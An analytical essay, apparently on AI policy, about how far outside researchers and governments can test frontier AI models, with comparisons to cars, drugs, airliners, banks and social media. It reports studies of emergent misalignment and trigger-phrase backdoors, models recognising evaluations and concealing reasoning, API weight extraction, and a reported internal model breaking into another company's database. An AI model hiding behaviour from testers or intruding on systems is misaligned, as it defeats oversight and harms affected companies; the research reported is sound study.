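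This does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice, since an attack on a computer either works or fails. Steady underlying improvement helps a regulator only if someone can measure it early and extrapolate from it.

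Small models can sometimes predict what larger ones will do, but not reliably. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned small models on a task so that the jump in performance appeared at a smaller scale, and could sometimes predict the jump for models with up to four times the computation. But the largest fully open models used 80 to 400 times less computation than Grok 4, a much wider gap. When Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at New York University reviewed earlier studies in 2025, they found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable line in only 39% of cases.

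AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. It declines to predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new training methods.

### A finding that carried over: emergent misalignment

The experiment behind Hadfield's hitman example is a good test of how well results from one model carry over to others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, none of them at a frontier developer, used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected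 questions were misaligned, for example praising tyrants, giving dangerous advice or expressing a wish to dominate humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The researchers ran two comparisons to find the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

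The group repeated the experiment on open-weight models. The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but in only about 5% of answers to the selected questions, and it was weaker still in some other open-weight models. In later tests on GPT-4.1, a newer closed model, it appeared in about half of the answers. An outsider with only the Qwen model would have discovered the problem but badly underestimated its size in the closed models.

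Open weights were more useful for learning how the effect works. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice and other harmful text instead of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and saw the effect in a model with half a billion weights, which a single consumer graphics card can run. They also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad answers, and suppressing it eliminated most of those answers. OpenAI's researchers, who could look inside GPT-4o, found a comparable pattern there. Outsiders had discovered the behaviour and traced a cause in small open models, but only OpenAI could check whether the same cause was at work in GPT-4o.

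## What can outside researchers test, and what is out of their reach?

Anyone with an API account can test a commercial model's skills, look for bias in its answers and study how people respond to it. Hadfield and Koh's unqualified claim that universities cannot evaluate frontier models therefore goes too far. But outsiders often cannot find out why a model behaves as it does, or what it would do without the developer's filters. They can test unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable, only if the developer gives them access.

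### What an API account is enough for

Researchers can test for bias without seeing inside a model. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a person in situations such as a car purchase. They changed only the person's name, so they could attribute any difference in the advice to the name. The advice was worse for names common among women and racial minorities, and worst for names common among Black women. Tracing the difference to particular training documents or to a step in post-training would require records that only the developers have.

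Outside researchers can also run experiments on people through an API. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Everyday use of a model is harder to study. Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free use of ChatGPT to anyone who let them record the exchanges, and collected a million conversations. However, people who agree to be recorded may ask different questions from those who talk to a chatbot in private.

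An API occasionally reveals something about the model itself. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen requests to two small OpenAI models, compared the probabilities that came back, and worked out the weights in each model's last layer for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

### Models that change or disappear

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model. About 100 academic papers had relied on it, according to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a special programme.

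A company can also change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether a number is prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, hardly better than guessing, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. They could compare the two because OpenAI still offered both under their dates. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that when a company keeps updating a model, even the team that ran an experiment may be unable to repeat it. He gives no example, but the withdrawal of Codex would have had the same effect.

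Governments can also interrupt research. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. The department lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. A researcher studying Fable would have lost access for at least 18 days.

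### Filters and hidden reasoning

Filters can also limit what a researcher learns about a model, as with Mythos and Fable. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) explains that version 5.1 of both is the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI research. If Fable refuses a question about a virus, a researcher can't tell whether the underlying model could answer it without the safeguards. Testing Fable with its filters is suitable for finding out what the public can get from Anthropic, but not what a thief could do with the weights.

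Developers first release some models to only a few chosen users. Google initially limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers. The test results came from Google, and Xataka found little independent verification of them.

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the full text. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed only a summary and warned users who tried to extract the rest that they could lose access. One of those users, Marco Figueroa, who worked on AI bug reporting at Mozilla, said the warning hindered his safety testing. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, because a rival can train its own model on it. In 2026 the company broke up a campaign to extract the reasoning, which it attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models.

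Hidden reasoning matters more as models get better at recognising tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated. Evaluators then have to guess how a model would behave if it did not recognise the test. The model's full reasoning might show that it had recognised the test, but this evidence is not dependable because some advanced models conceal their reasoning or explain it misleadingly, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

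### Rules that can end an account

Testing a safeguard means trying to get past it, which developers' terms of use generally forbid. The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of film stills, and the company banned him. His investigation of possible copyright infringement was of obvious public interest and embarrassing to the company.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed two protections for researchers. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed established rules for reporting security flaws. They would also protect researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue would be little help to someone whose account the company had closed. For example, universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, or suspended researchers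 could get an independent appeal. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

The proposal has had limited effect. Later in 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that an exemption would not have helped, because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research. It binds only companies that adopt it, so researchers' protection still depends largely on the company they are testing.

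### What testing costs, and who helps to pay

A single test is usually cheap, but a thorough evaluation needs many of them. In 2025, a group led by Kapoor spent about $40,000, or about $1.84 a run, on 21,730 runs of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

Rare failures are especially expensive to find. If a failure occurs with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3/p runs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that is about 30,000 runs, or $55,000 at the same price. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for 543 such runs. A researcher who saw no failures in those runs could conclude only that the rate was probably below one in 180. Short conversations cost less than agent runs, so the same credits would buy more runs of an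 ordinary chatbot test.

More money would not help outside testers who get early access to a model. Axios reports that they often share one connection with a cap on the number of requests and run out of time before the release.

Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers access to AI models or computing, six of them run by developers. She expected many hidden requirements for universities and found only three across all ten. The terms were much less clear about what happens after a researcher gets an award. Six programmes did not state how long access would last, and seven did not report whether recipients used it or what they achieved. Five to seven did not say who was responsible for how the account was used. She gives a range because AI models helped her classify the terms in two passes, which disagreed.

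Lavinda also followed a single award, a 25-seat workspace that she administered. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even a free AI product. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later she had no decision, and the university had still not replied when the paper came out. The obstacle in this case was the university, not the developer, but one participant's account can't show how common such delays are.

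These programmes would not supply the information Hadfield wants. They provide credits, seats and computing time, with some specialised access for life scientists. None of the awards Lavinda lists is for training data or a frontier model's weights.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Memorised answers can make a weaker model look as good as a stronger one. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 70% of the rest. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, the same as a model that has memorised nothing but can solve 76% of the problems.

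SWE-bench Verified, the programming test on which GLM-5.2 came close to GPT-5.5, is vulnerable to this because its 500 problems come from public software projects whose solutions are also online. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit in which it found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that scores well above 84% has therefore passed some of these flawed checks, perhaps because it remembers the expected solution or because it guessed the expected form.

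Outsiders can look for contamination without the training data. They can give a model the start of a problem and see whether it recites the rest word for word, though a model that doesn't may still have learned the answer. A better method is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, wrote over 1,000 school mathematics problems to match a well-known public test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Such tests are expensive to write, and running one through an API sends the questions to the developer's computers.

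Mossel would require anyone who claims that a model has discovered something to publish the training data along with a tool for searching it. Otherwise, he argues, nobody can tell whether the result was new or already in the data. He acknowledges that a search could still miss an idea expressed in different words or another language. Hadfield is therefore right that inputs matter to evaluation, but they matter more for some questions than for others. The bias experiment needed no access to them because it compared a model's answers with each other, but evaluating a claim that a model can reason its way to something new depends heavily on knowing what was in its training data.

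### Models that only staff can use

Companies have ordinary reasons to use a model internally before they release it. The America First Policy Institute explains that staff need weeks to train it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at important tasks. Companies also have a growing incentive to keep a model to themselves. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a model that speeds up AI research is valuable to its developer partly because competitors don't have it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that this could become a "winner takes all" contest, in which the leading company uses its best models to get further ahead and releases less.

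In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Outsiders who tested the cheaper models would then learn little about the original.

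*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* counts even models that customers can buy as internal if the developer's staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data. Inside the company, such a model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A customer can test the commercial version but cannot see what the model does in the developer's own systems.

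Outside researchers can't buy access to an unreleased model, and often they don't know it exists. The public learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026 because the company had misconfigured its website software and left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the model only after the leak. Some companies have no product for outsiders to test. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model.

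The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz titled a 2026 editorial in *Science* "Who checks what AI can do?" For unreleased models, only the developer and anyone it chooses to let in can check. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why letting outsiders test every model before its release would not be enough. Crash tests before sale work for cars because the main danger is to people who buy and use them, but an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still working on it. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reported that OpenAI models never available to the public had broken into another company's database.

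Outsiders can still check some of an internal model's output. An unreleased version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and other mathematicians can check such a proof without the model. But they cannot learn from the proof alone how much of the work the mathematician did or how many attempts failed.

### How far ahead are they?

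The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but does not explain how it arrived at the figure. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His figure covers everything useful that an employee learns, such as how the company trains models to behave, and he calls advance knowledge of new models secondary. The two estimates only weakly support each other because they measure different things.

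The histories of particular models give periods from one month to ten, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) supplies one of them.

| Source | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute | Capability lead of undisclosed models, early 2026 | About 2 months |
| Buck and Anders | Value of an employee's information | 2.5 months |
| *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* | GPT-4, internal use before release | 6 months |
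| Buck and Anders | GPT-4, end of pre-training to release | About 7 months |
| Buck and Anders | o1, first known existence to release | 10 months |
| America First Policy Institute | o3, announcement to release | 4 months |
| Buck and Anders | Claude Mythos, internal use to published test results | 1 month |

A delay before release doesn't measure a lead in capability, because the company may spend six months improving the model, or a competitor may release something equally good in the meantime. The public also knew about o3 during its four-month delay, though only what OpenAI chose to announce. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind released closed models in May 2026. If the two-month estimate is right, they were about six months behind the best internal ones.

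Sources disagree about whether the gap between companies' unreleased and public models is growing. Buck and Anders thought that competition was pushing companies to release models sooner, though they expected this to reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give their strongest models to a few trusted users first. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), a more recent report that drew on more than two dozen sources, supports the second view. Business Today's account of the report describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones, but no outsider can check that comparison.

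Releasing models sooner would let more people test them. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for prompt release mainly for other reasons, including the danger that a few people could gain extreme power from models nobody else has. It accepts that someone concerned only with misuse over the next few weeks or months might prefer to wait. As a compromise, the companies are reportedly considering letting customers use the most advanced models only through business, scientific or mathematical applications. Researchers could test those applications, but they would learn less about the underlying model than they do from an API, a problem Buck and Anders warn about with such products in general.

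## Is AI the first technology that outsiders cannot reproduce or test?

Makers of cars, drugs and aircraft also keep their unfinished products private. Hadfield's fourth premise is that outsiders can buy the finished product, take it apart and use public science to predict how it will perform. This is broadly true of cars, but much less true of drugs and airliners, whose regulators depend heavily on information from the manufacturer, and hardly true at all of social media platforms. AI is therefore not the first technology that outsiders cannot reproduce or properly test, although it combines several old difficulties in an unusual way.

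### Who says "first"?

Hadfield's wording leaves room for precedents. In her 2026 paper, she writes that researchers' inability to reproduce the largest models is "in stark contrast with other complex technologies built inside private companies". Later in the paper, she calls the government's lack of knowledge "a relatively new problem".

Others have made bolder claims about how AI differs from earlier technologies, though on different points. On a panel that included Hadfield, On with Kara Swisher's *AI Ethics and Safety* (2025), Swisher remarked that universities had been relevant in every previous technological revolution. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told the same panel that "we have never had technology in this way", meaning so invasive and yet so closed to influence from its users. On the podcast Practical AI, Ben Buchanan, who advised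 the Biden White House on AI, called AI the first revolutionary technology in about a hundred years to come from the private sector. A speaker in Capitalisn't's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* challenged the others to name any historical analogue for governing AI.

None of them claims that AI is the first technology that outsiders can neither reproduce nor test. That claim is the strong form of Hadfield's premise, and one good precedent is enough to refute it.

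The transistor is an exception to Buchanan's claim. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, invented it in 1947. In 1952, Bell Labs began teaching other companies that paid $25,000 in advance how to make transistors. A private company can therefore produce a revolutionary technology without keeping it secret from the public.

### AI itself was easier to copy in 2019

OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, partly because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size with similar test scores. They did not have OpenAI's training text, so they put together a substitute. They estimated that the computation cost about $50,000. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 is nearly 10,000 times as much.

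Companies were also more willing to publish at the time. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes AI as an exception in a secretive industry, because for about a decade companies had attracted academics partly by letting them keep publishing. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* attributes the later retreat from publishing to commercial pressure and fierce competition.

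Outsiders had difficulty reproducing AI systems even before frontier models, when research was more open. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018) reported that in a sample of 400 papers from leading AI conferences, only 6% of the presenters shared their code and a third shared their data. The obstacle then was researchers' poor habits, which a determined student could get around. Cost and deliberate secrecy have since made reproducing AI systems much harder.

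### Four questions about eight technologies

In the table, "outsiders" means university and government researchers. It excludes rival companies, which can often build what these researchers cannot. "Rebuilding" a technology means making something equivalent, not necessarily an exact copy.

| Technology | Can outsiders buy and test it? | Does public science predict its behaviour? | Can outsiders rebuild it? | What can the state compel? |
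|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Mostly, apart from its software | In part; they can build and test designs | Approval tests, documents, recalls |
| New drug | Only after approval, at great expense | Poorly; most candidates fail in trials | Often, if the molecule is simple | Trial data, factory inspections |
| Airliner | In theory, but the price is prohibitive | Mostly, apart from its software | No | Design documents, test flights, grounding |
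| Nuclear weapon | No | Well | Only a few states can | Nearly everything, as the owner |
| Large particle accelerator | They can apply to use it | The machine, yes; its discoveries, no | Only groups of states can | Publication, through the founding treaty |
| Social media platform | Only through accounts and limited data | Poorly | The software, but not its users | In the EU, internal data and explanations |
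| Large bank | No | Partly | No | Almost any record; stress tests |
| Frontier AI model | Released models, mostly through an API | Average loss well, behaviour poorly | Universities cannot | Varies by country; testing before release is mostly voluntary |

### Cars: the case that suits Hadfield best

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They had a grant of less than $100,000 from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. But the Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

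Volkswagen had written software that detected official tests and turned up the emission controls during them. Outsiders discovered the problem, but the company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after federal and California regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The outsiders needed a regulator with power over sales to get an explanation.

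Independent researchers later found out how the deception worked. In 2017, a group that included Thorsten Holz, who wrote the *Science* editorial on who checks AI, examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating device in more than 400. The code compared the distance a car had covered over time with the known pattern of the official tests. The researchers could read those conditions directly in the code, which nobody can yet do with a neural network.

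The case also supports Hadfield's contrast because Volkswagen did not know when the university was driving its cars, whereas every request to a model behind an API passes through the developer's computers. But it also shows that a right to buy and test a product achieves little if nobody uses it. Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States since the 2009 model year. The regulators' standard test was so predictable that software could recognise it, much as some AI models now recognise evaluations.

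### Drugs: regulators rely on the maker's evidence

The company developing a new drug runs the trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it to hand over the results, including data on individual patients. The agency's statisticians can then redo the analysis. Hadfield and Koh write that regulators do not need access to the internal processes of car and drug manufacturers, because they can "simply test the final products or draw on public domain science", but this is a poor description of how new drugs are regulated.

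Repeating drug trials would be very expensive. Thomas Moore and colleagues found a median cost of $19 million for the main trials behind drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. At that price, repeating two trials for each of the roughly 50 new drugs approved in a typical year would cost about $1.9 billion annually. It would also expose more patients to a placebo or an unproven treatment. Regulators solved the problem by compelling disclosure rather than repeating the trials.

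*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites the FDA to support the claim that other high-stakes industries do not leave companies to evaluate their own risks. Drug companies do evaluate the risks of their own drugs, but they follow rules they did not write, and the FDA checks their work and can refuse approval.

Public science also doesn't predict a drug's effects very well. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though companies choose them carefully. Hadfield makes a stronger argument in her later paper, that drug developers can draw on science to know which risks to look for, how to conduct a trial and how to analyse the results statistically. Medical researchers have an agreed way to measure effects they cannot predict, but AI developers' tests for dangerous behaviour are, in her words, "largely ad hoc and constantly shifting".

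Once a drug is on sale, independent researchers can test it. In a trial that ended in 2002, the US National Institutes of Health gave more than 40,000 patients one of several blood pressure drugs and found that a cheap old diuretic worked at least as well as newer ones. Such tests are possible only because the public can fund them and the drug stays the same for years.

Other scientists do not automatically get the access that regulators have. In 2009, researchers at the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for its full trial reports on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which they received in 2013. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. By then the British government had spent more than £400 million on a stockpile.

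### The tension in Hadfield and Koh

Hadfield and Koh deny that regulators need to see inside drug companies, but a paragraph later they point out that inspectors enter drug factories to check compliance with manufacturing requirements. The two statements can be reconciled, since a trial shows whether a drug works and an inspection shows whether the factory keeps making the drug that passed the trial. On this reading, regulators need access to production but can judge safety from the product.

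In practice, regulators cannot fully separate testing a product from examining how it is made. In early 2008, patients in the United States began to have severe reactions to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had mixed in a cheap substance that the standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. Regulators linked the contamination to dozens of deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. Information about how suppliers made the drug might have revealed the danger that tests on the finished product missed.

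So the claim that regulators elsewhere manage without internal information is wrong. Their point that inspectors' access followed from rules about what drug makers must do still holds, and the rules for frontier models are much less settled. Even so, the drug precedent helps Hadfield's proposal more than her contrast does, because it shows that governments can obtain a company's secrets without publishing them.

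### Airliners: what a regulator misses when it delegates

A university could not afford to buy and test a Boeing 737 MAX, which had a list price of more than $120 million. The public relied on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new program, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In Boeing's original safety assessment, MCAS moved the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing increased this to 2.5 degrees during development, but many of the FAA's engineers did not know about the change. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge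 it independently.

Hadfield's example of conventional software is an autopilot, whose behaviour engineers can predict and whose failures they can trace. She is right about tracing failures, since investigators did trace those of MCAS. But being able to predict the software's behaviour in principle was little use to the FAA, which lacked the current design. In that respect, the agency was in much the same position as a government that learns about a model from its developer.

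The case also bears on Hadfield's preferred remedy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, she proposes that governments license independent private regulators and that AI companies choose which one to buy oversight from. She points out that five countries already accept audits of medical device makers by certifiers on a shared list. These certifiers are more independent than Boeing's own employees, but an outside certifier can still miss fraud. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

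### Technologies that universities could never rebuild

Hadfield adds that many important technologies were protected by patents, which must disclose how an invention works. But patents often leave out the practical knowledge needed to use the invention. Before the First World War, the German company BASF learned to make ammonia, which was essential for fertiliser and explosives, from nitrogen in the air. The United States government seized the German patents during the war and built a plant in Alabama to use a version of the process, but the plant never worked properly. American companies mastered the process a few years later, but for a time a rich state could not reproduce a private company's technology even with its patents.

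Nuclear weapons were out of universities' reach from the start because of their cost and the government's control of uranium and plutonium. The science was less of an obstacle. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Hadfield allows for such cases, noting that governments funded and helped develop military technology. Private companies such as DuPont ran some of the factories, but they worked for the state, which knew what they were making. With frontier AI, the government has to ask the company for that knowledge.

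No university could build the Large Hadron Collider either. It cost several billion dollars, and physicists have no second machine on which to repeat its experiments. To check results, CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, relies on two groups, each with thousands of scientists, that built separate detectors on the same ring and analysed their data independently. In 2012 both reported the particle now known as the Higgs boson. CERN's founding treaty also requires it to publish its findings. Outsiders can still scrutinise an experiment that nobody can afford to repeat elsewhere if they can use the equipment and see the data.

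### Social media: the closest precedent

Social media platforms were already difficult for outsiders to reproduce or test before ChatGPT came out, which refutes the strong claim that AI was the first such technology. Researchers can open an account on Facebook or TikTok, but they see only what the platform selects for that account, not what billions of other users receive or how the company ranks it. They could write similar software, but they could not recreate the users, whose behaviour determines much of what the software does. The ranking systems also learn from data and change often.

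For years, social media researchers depended on what the companies were willing to give them. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given academics left out about half of its American users. It had also let outside academics study its effects during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The phrase also fits much current access to AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can choose which employees some of its outside assessors may speak to.

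The European Union then made part of this access a legal right. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and require a company to explain how its recommendation system works. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The regulator checks their independence, funding and data security and, if it approves, orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security.

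The procedure for internal data took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. A separate provision covers public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data. The law gives outsiders a way to study a platform without relying on the company's goodwill, though it does not make the platform reproducible.

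### Banks: full access and missed warnings

People cannot tell whether a bank is solvent by opening an account there, so governments have given supervisors the power to examine banks' books. Teams of examiners work permanently at the largest American banks. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Anthropic has cited this arrangement as a model for outside AI evaluators.

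Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined recession. In 2009, the Federal Reserve tested 19 large banking groups and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The banks supply the data, but the Federal Reserve now estimates their losses itself. A bank that knows the scenario and the formulas can game the test by favouring assets that look safe under both.

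Even supervisors with good access can misjudge a company's risks, or understand them and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet due for a Federal Reserve stress test, and the recent tests had used scenarios with falling rates anyway. Examiners inside an AI company could likewise test for the wrong danger, or report the right one to an agency that does too little about it.

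### Is AI a "normal technology"?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI can be important and still be a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They distinguish a new AI method from the products people build with it, and those products from their adoption by businesses and public bodies. They argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work and safety requirements slow the riskiest uses.

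If most harm comes from particular uses, a hospital regulator can examine a diagnostic product and a bank supervisor can examine a lending system without first understanding the underlying model. Slow adoption would also give governments time to learn from early accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor still support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more public evidence about how people use AI.

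Hadfield replies that transformative AI is not a normal technology that governments can regulate "just through normal legal methods". One reason is that legislatures and courts work far more slowly than developers. She also expects AI agents to make contracts, hire people and run businesses, but the law has no way yet to identify them or hold them responsible. Her argument assumes that AI will develop as the people building and funding it expect.

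Much of the dispute is therefore about pace, and neither side can settle it by pointing to how other technologies spread. However, Hadfield's case for a register of models does not depend on her forecast. Both sides compare AI to electricity, which governments regulate directly even though it is a normal technology. If the normal-technology view is right, seeing inside a model is less urgent, but outsiders may still be unable to do it.

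Both sides also accept that methods for testing AI are immature. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss demonstrations in which a company gives a model one long real-world task, runs it once and describes what happened. They think dismissing these demonstrations as publicity would be a mistake, but they want new standards for conducting them. Drug regulators, unlike those testing AI, have had decades to establish what counts as a convincing trial.

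Evidence from products also comes too late when a model does harm while still internal to the company. Transformer compares ordinary internal testing to General Motors letting employees drive souped-up trucks in a locked arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was more like a test flight crashing onto people on the ground.

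Other industries also build dangerous prototypes, but their regulators step in earlier. An American drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before the first human trial, and an aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate before the first flight. An AI developer in the United States needs no equivalent permission to start using a new model internally.

### Old difficulties in a new combination

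Each of the difficulties with AI has a precedent. A rich government failed to copy a process that BASF had developed. Drug companies produce the evidence about their own products, the FAA relied on Boeing, and social media companies run changing systems that outsiders see only in part. On The Geek in Review, the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba traces the state's dependence on private technology companies back to the 1930s.

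When outsiders could not reproduce or fully examine earlier technologies, public institutions usually had some way to compensate. Outsiders could not rebuild an airliner, but its engineering was well understood. Scientists could not predict what a new drug would do, but the state could demand the trial data. Governments kept nuclear weapons secret from the public but had the information themselves. Universities cannot build an equivalent of a frontier model, no established science predicts its behaviour, and it usually runs on the developer's own computers, where the company can change or withdraw it. Governments can compel evidence about drugs and banks, which makes up for similar weaknesses, but in many places their power to do so for frontier models is still new or missing.

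Even a government with its own expert testers may need the developer's permission to test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It could not buy access afterwards as an ordinary customer, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners. Volkswagen had no such control over who drove its cars, so outsiders could test them without its permission.

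Part of this combination could change quickly, because a legislature can create a right to information, as the EU did for social media, without waiting for cheaper chips or a theory of neural networks. Using the information would be harder, because regulators would still lack agreed tests like those that make a drug company's data useful to the FDA.

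## What can governments see today, and what must they take on trust?

The American and British governments can examine frontier models in ways that universities cannot. Leading developers let government testers try models before release, sometimes in versions with weaker safeguards. But this access is voluntary and covers only the models a developer submits. Officials rely on the developer to tell them how it made a model, whether the released version matches the one they tested, and what the model has done in use. Most of what American testers find stays inside the government.

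### Four jobs that need information

A regulator needs information to notice new capabilities, judge developers' safety claims, write rules and investigate incidents. Any of these tasks can go wrong if the developer is the only source of that information.

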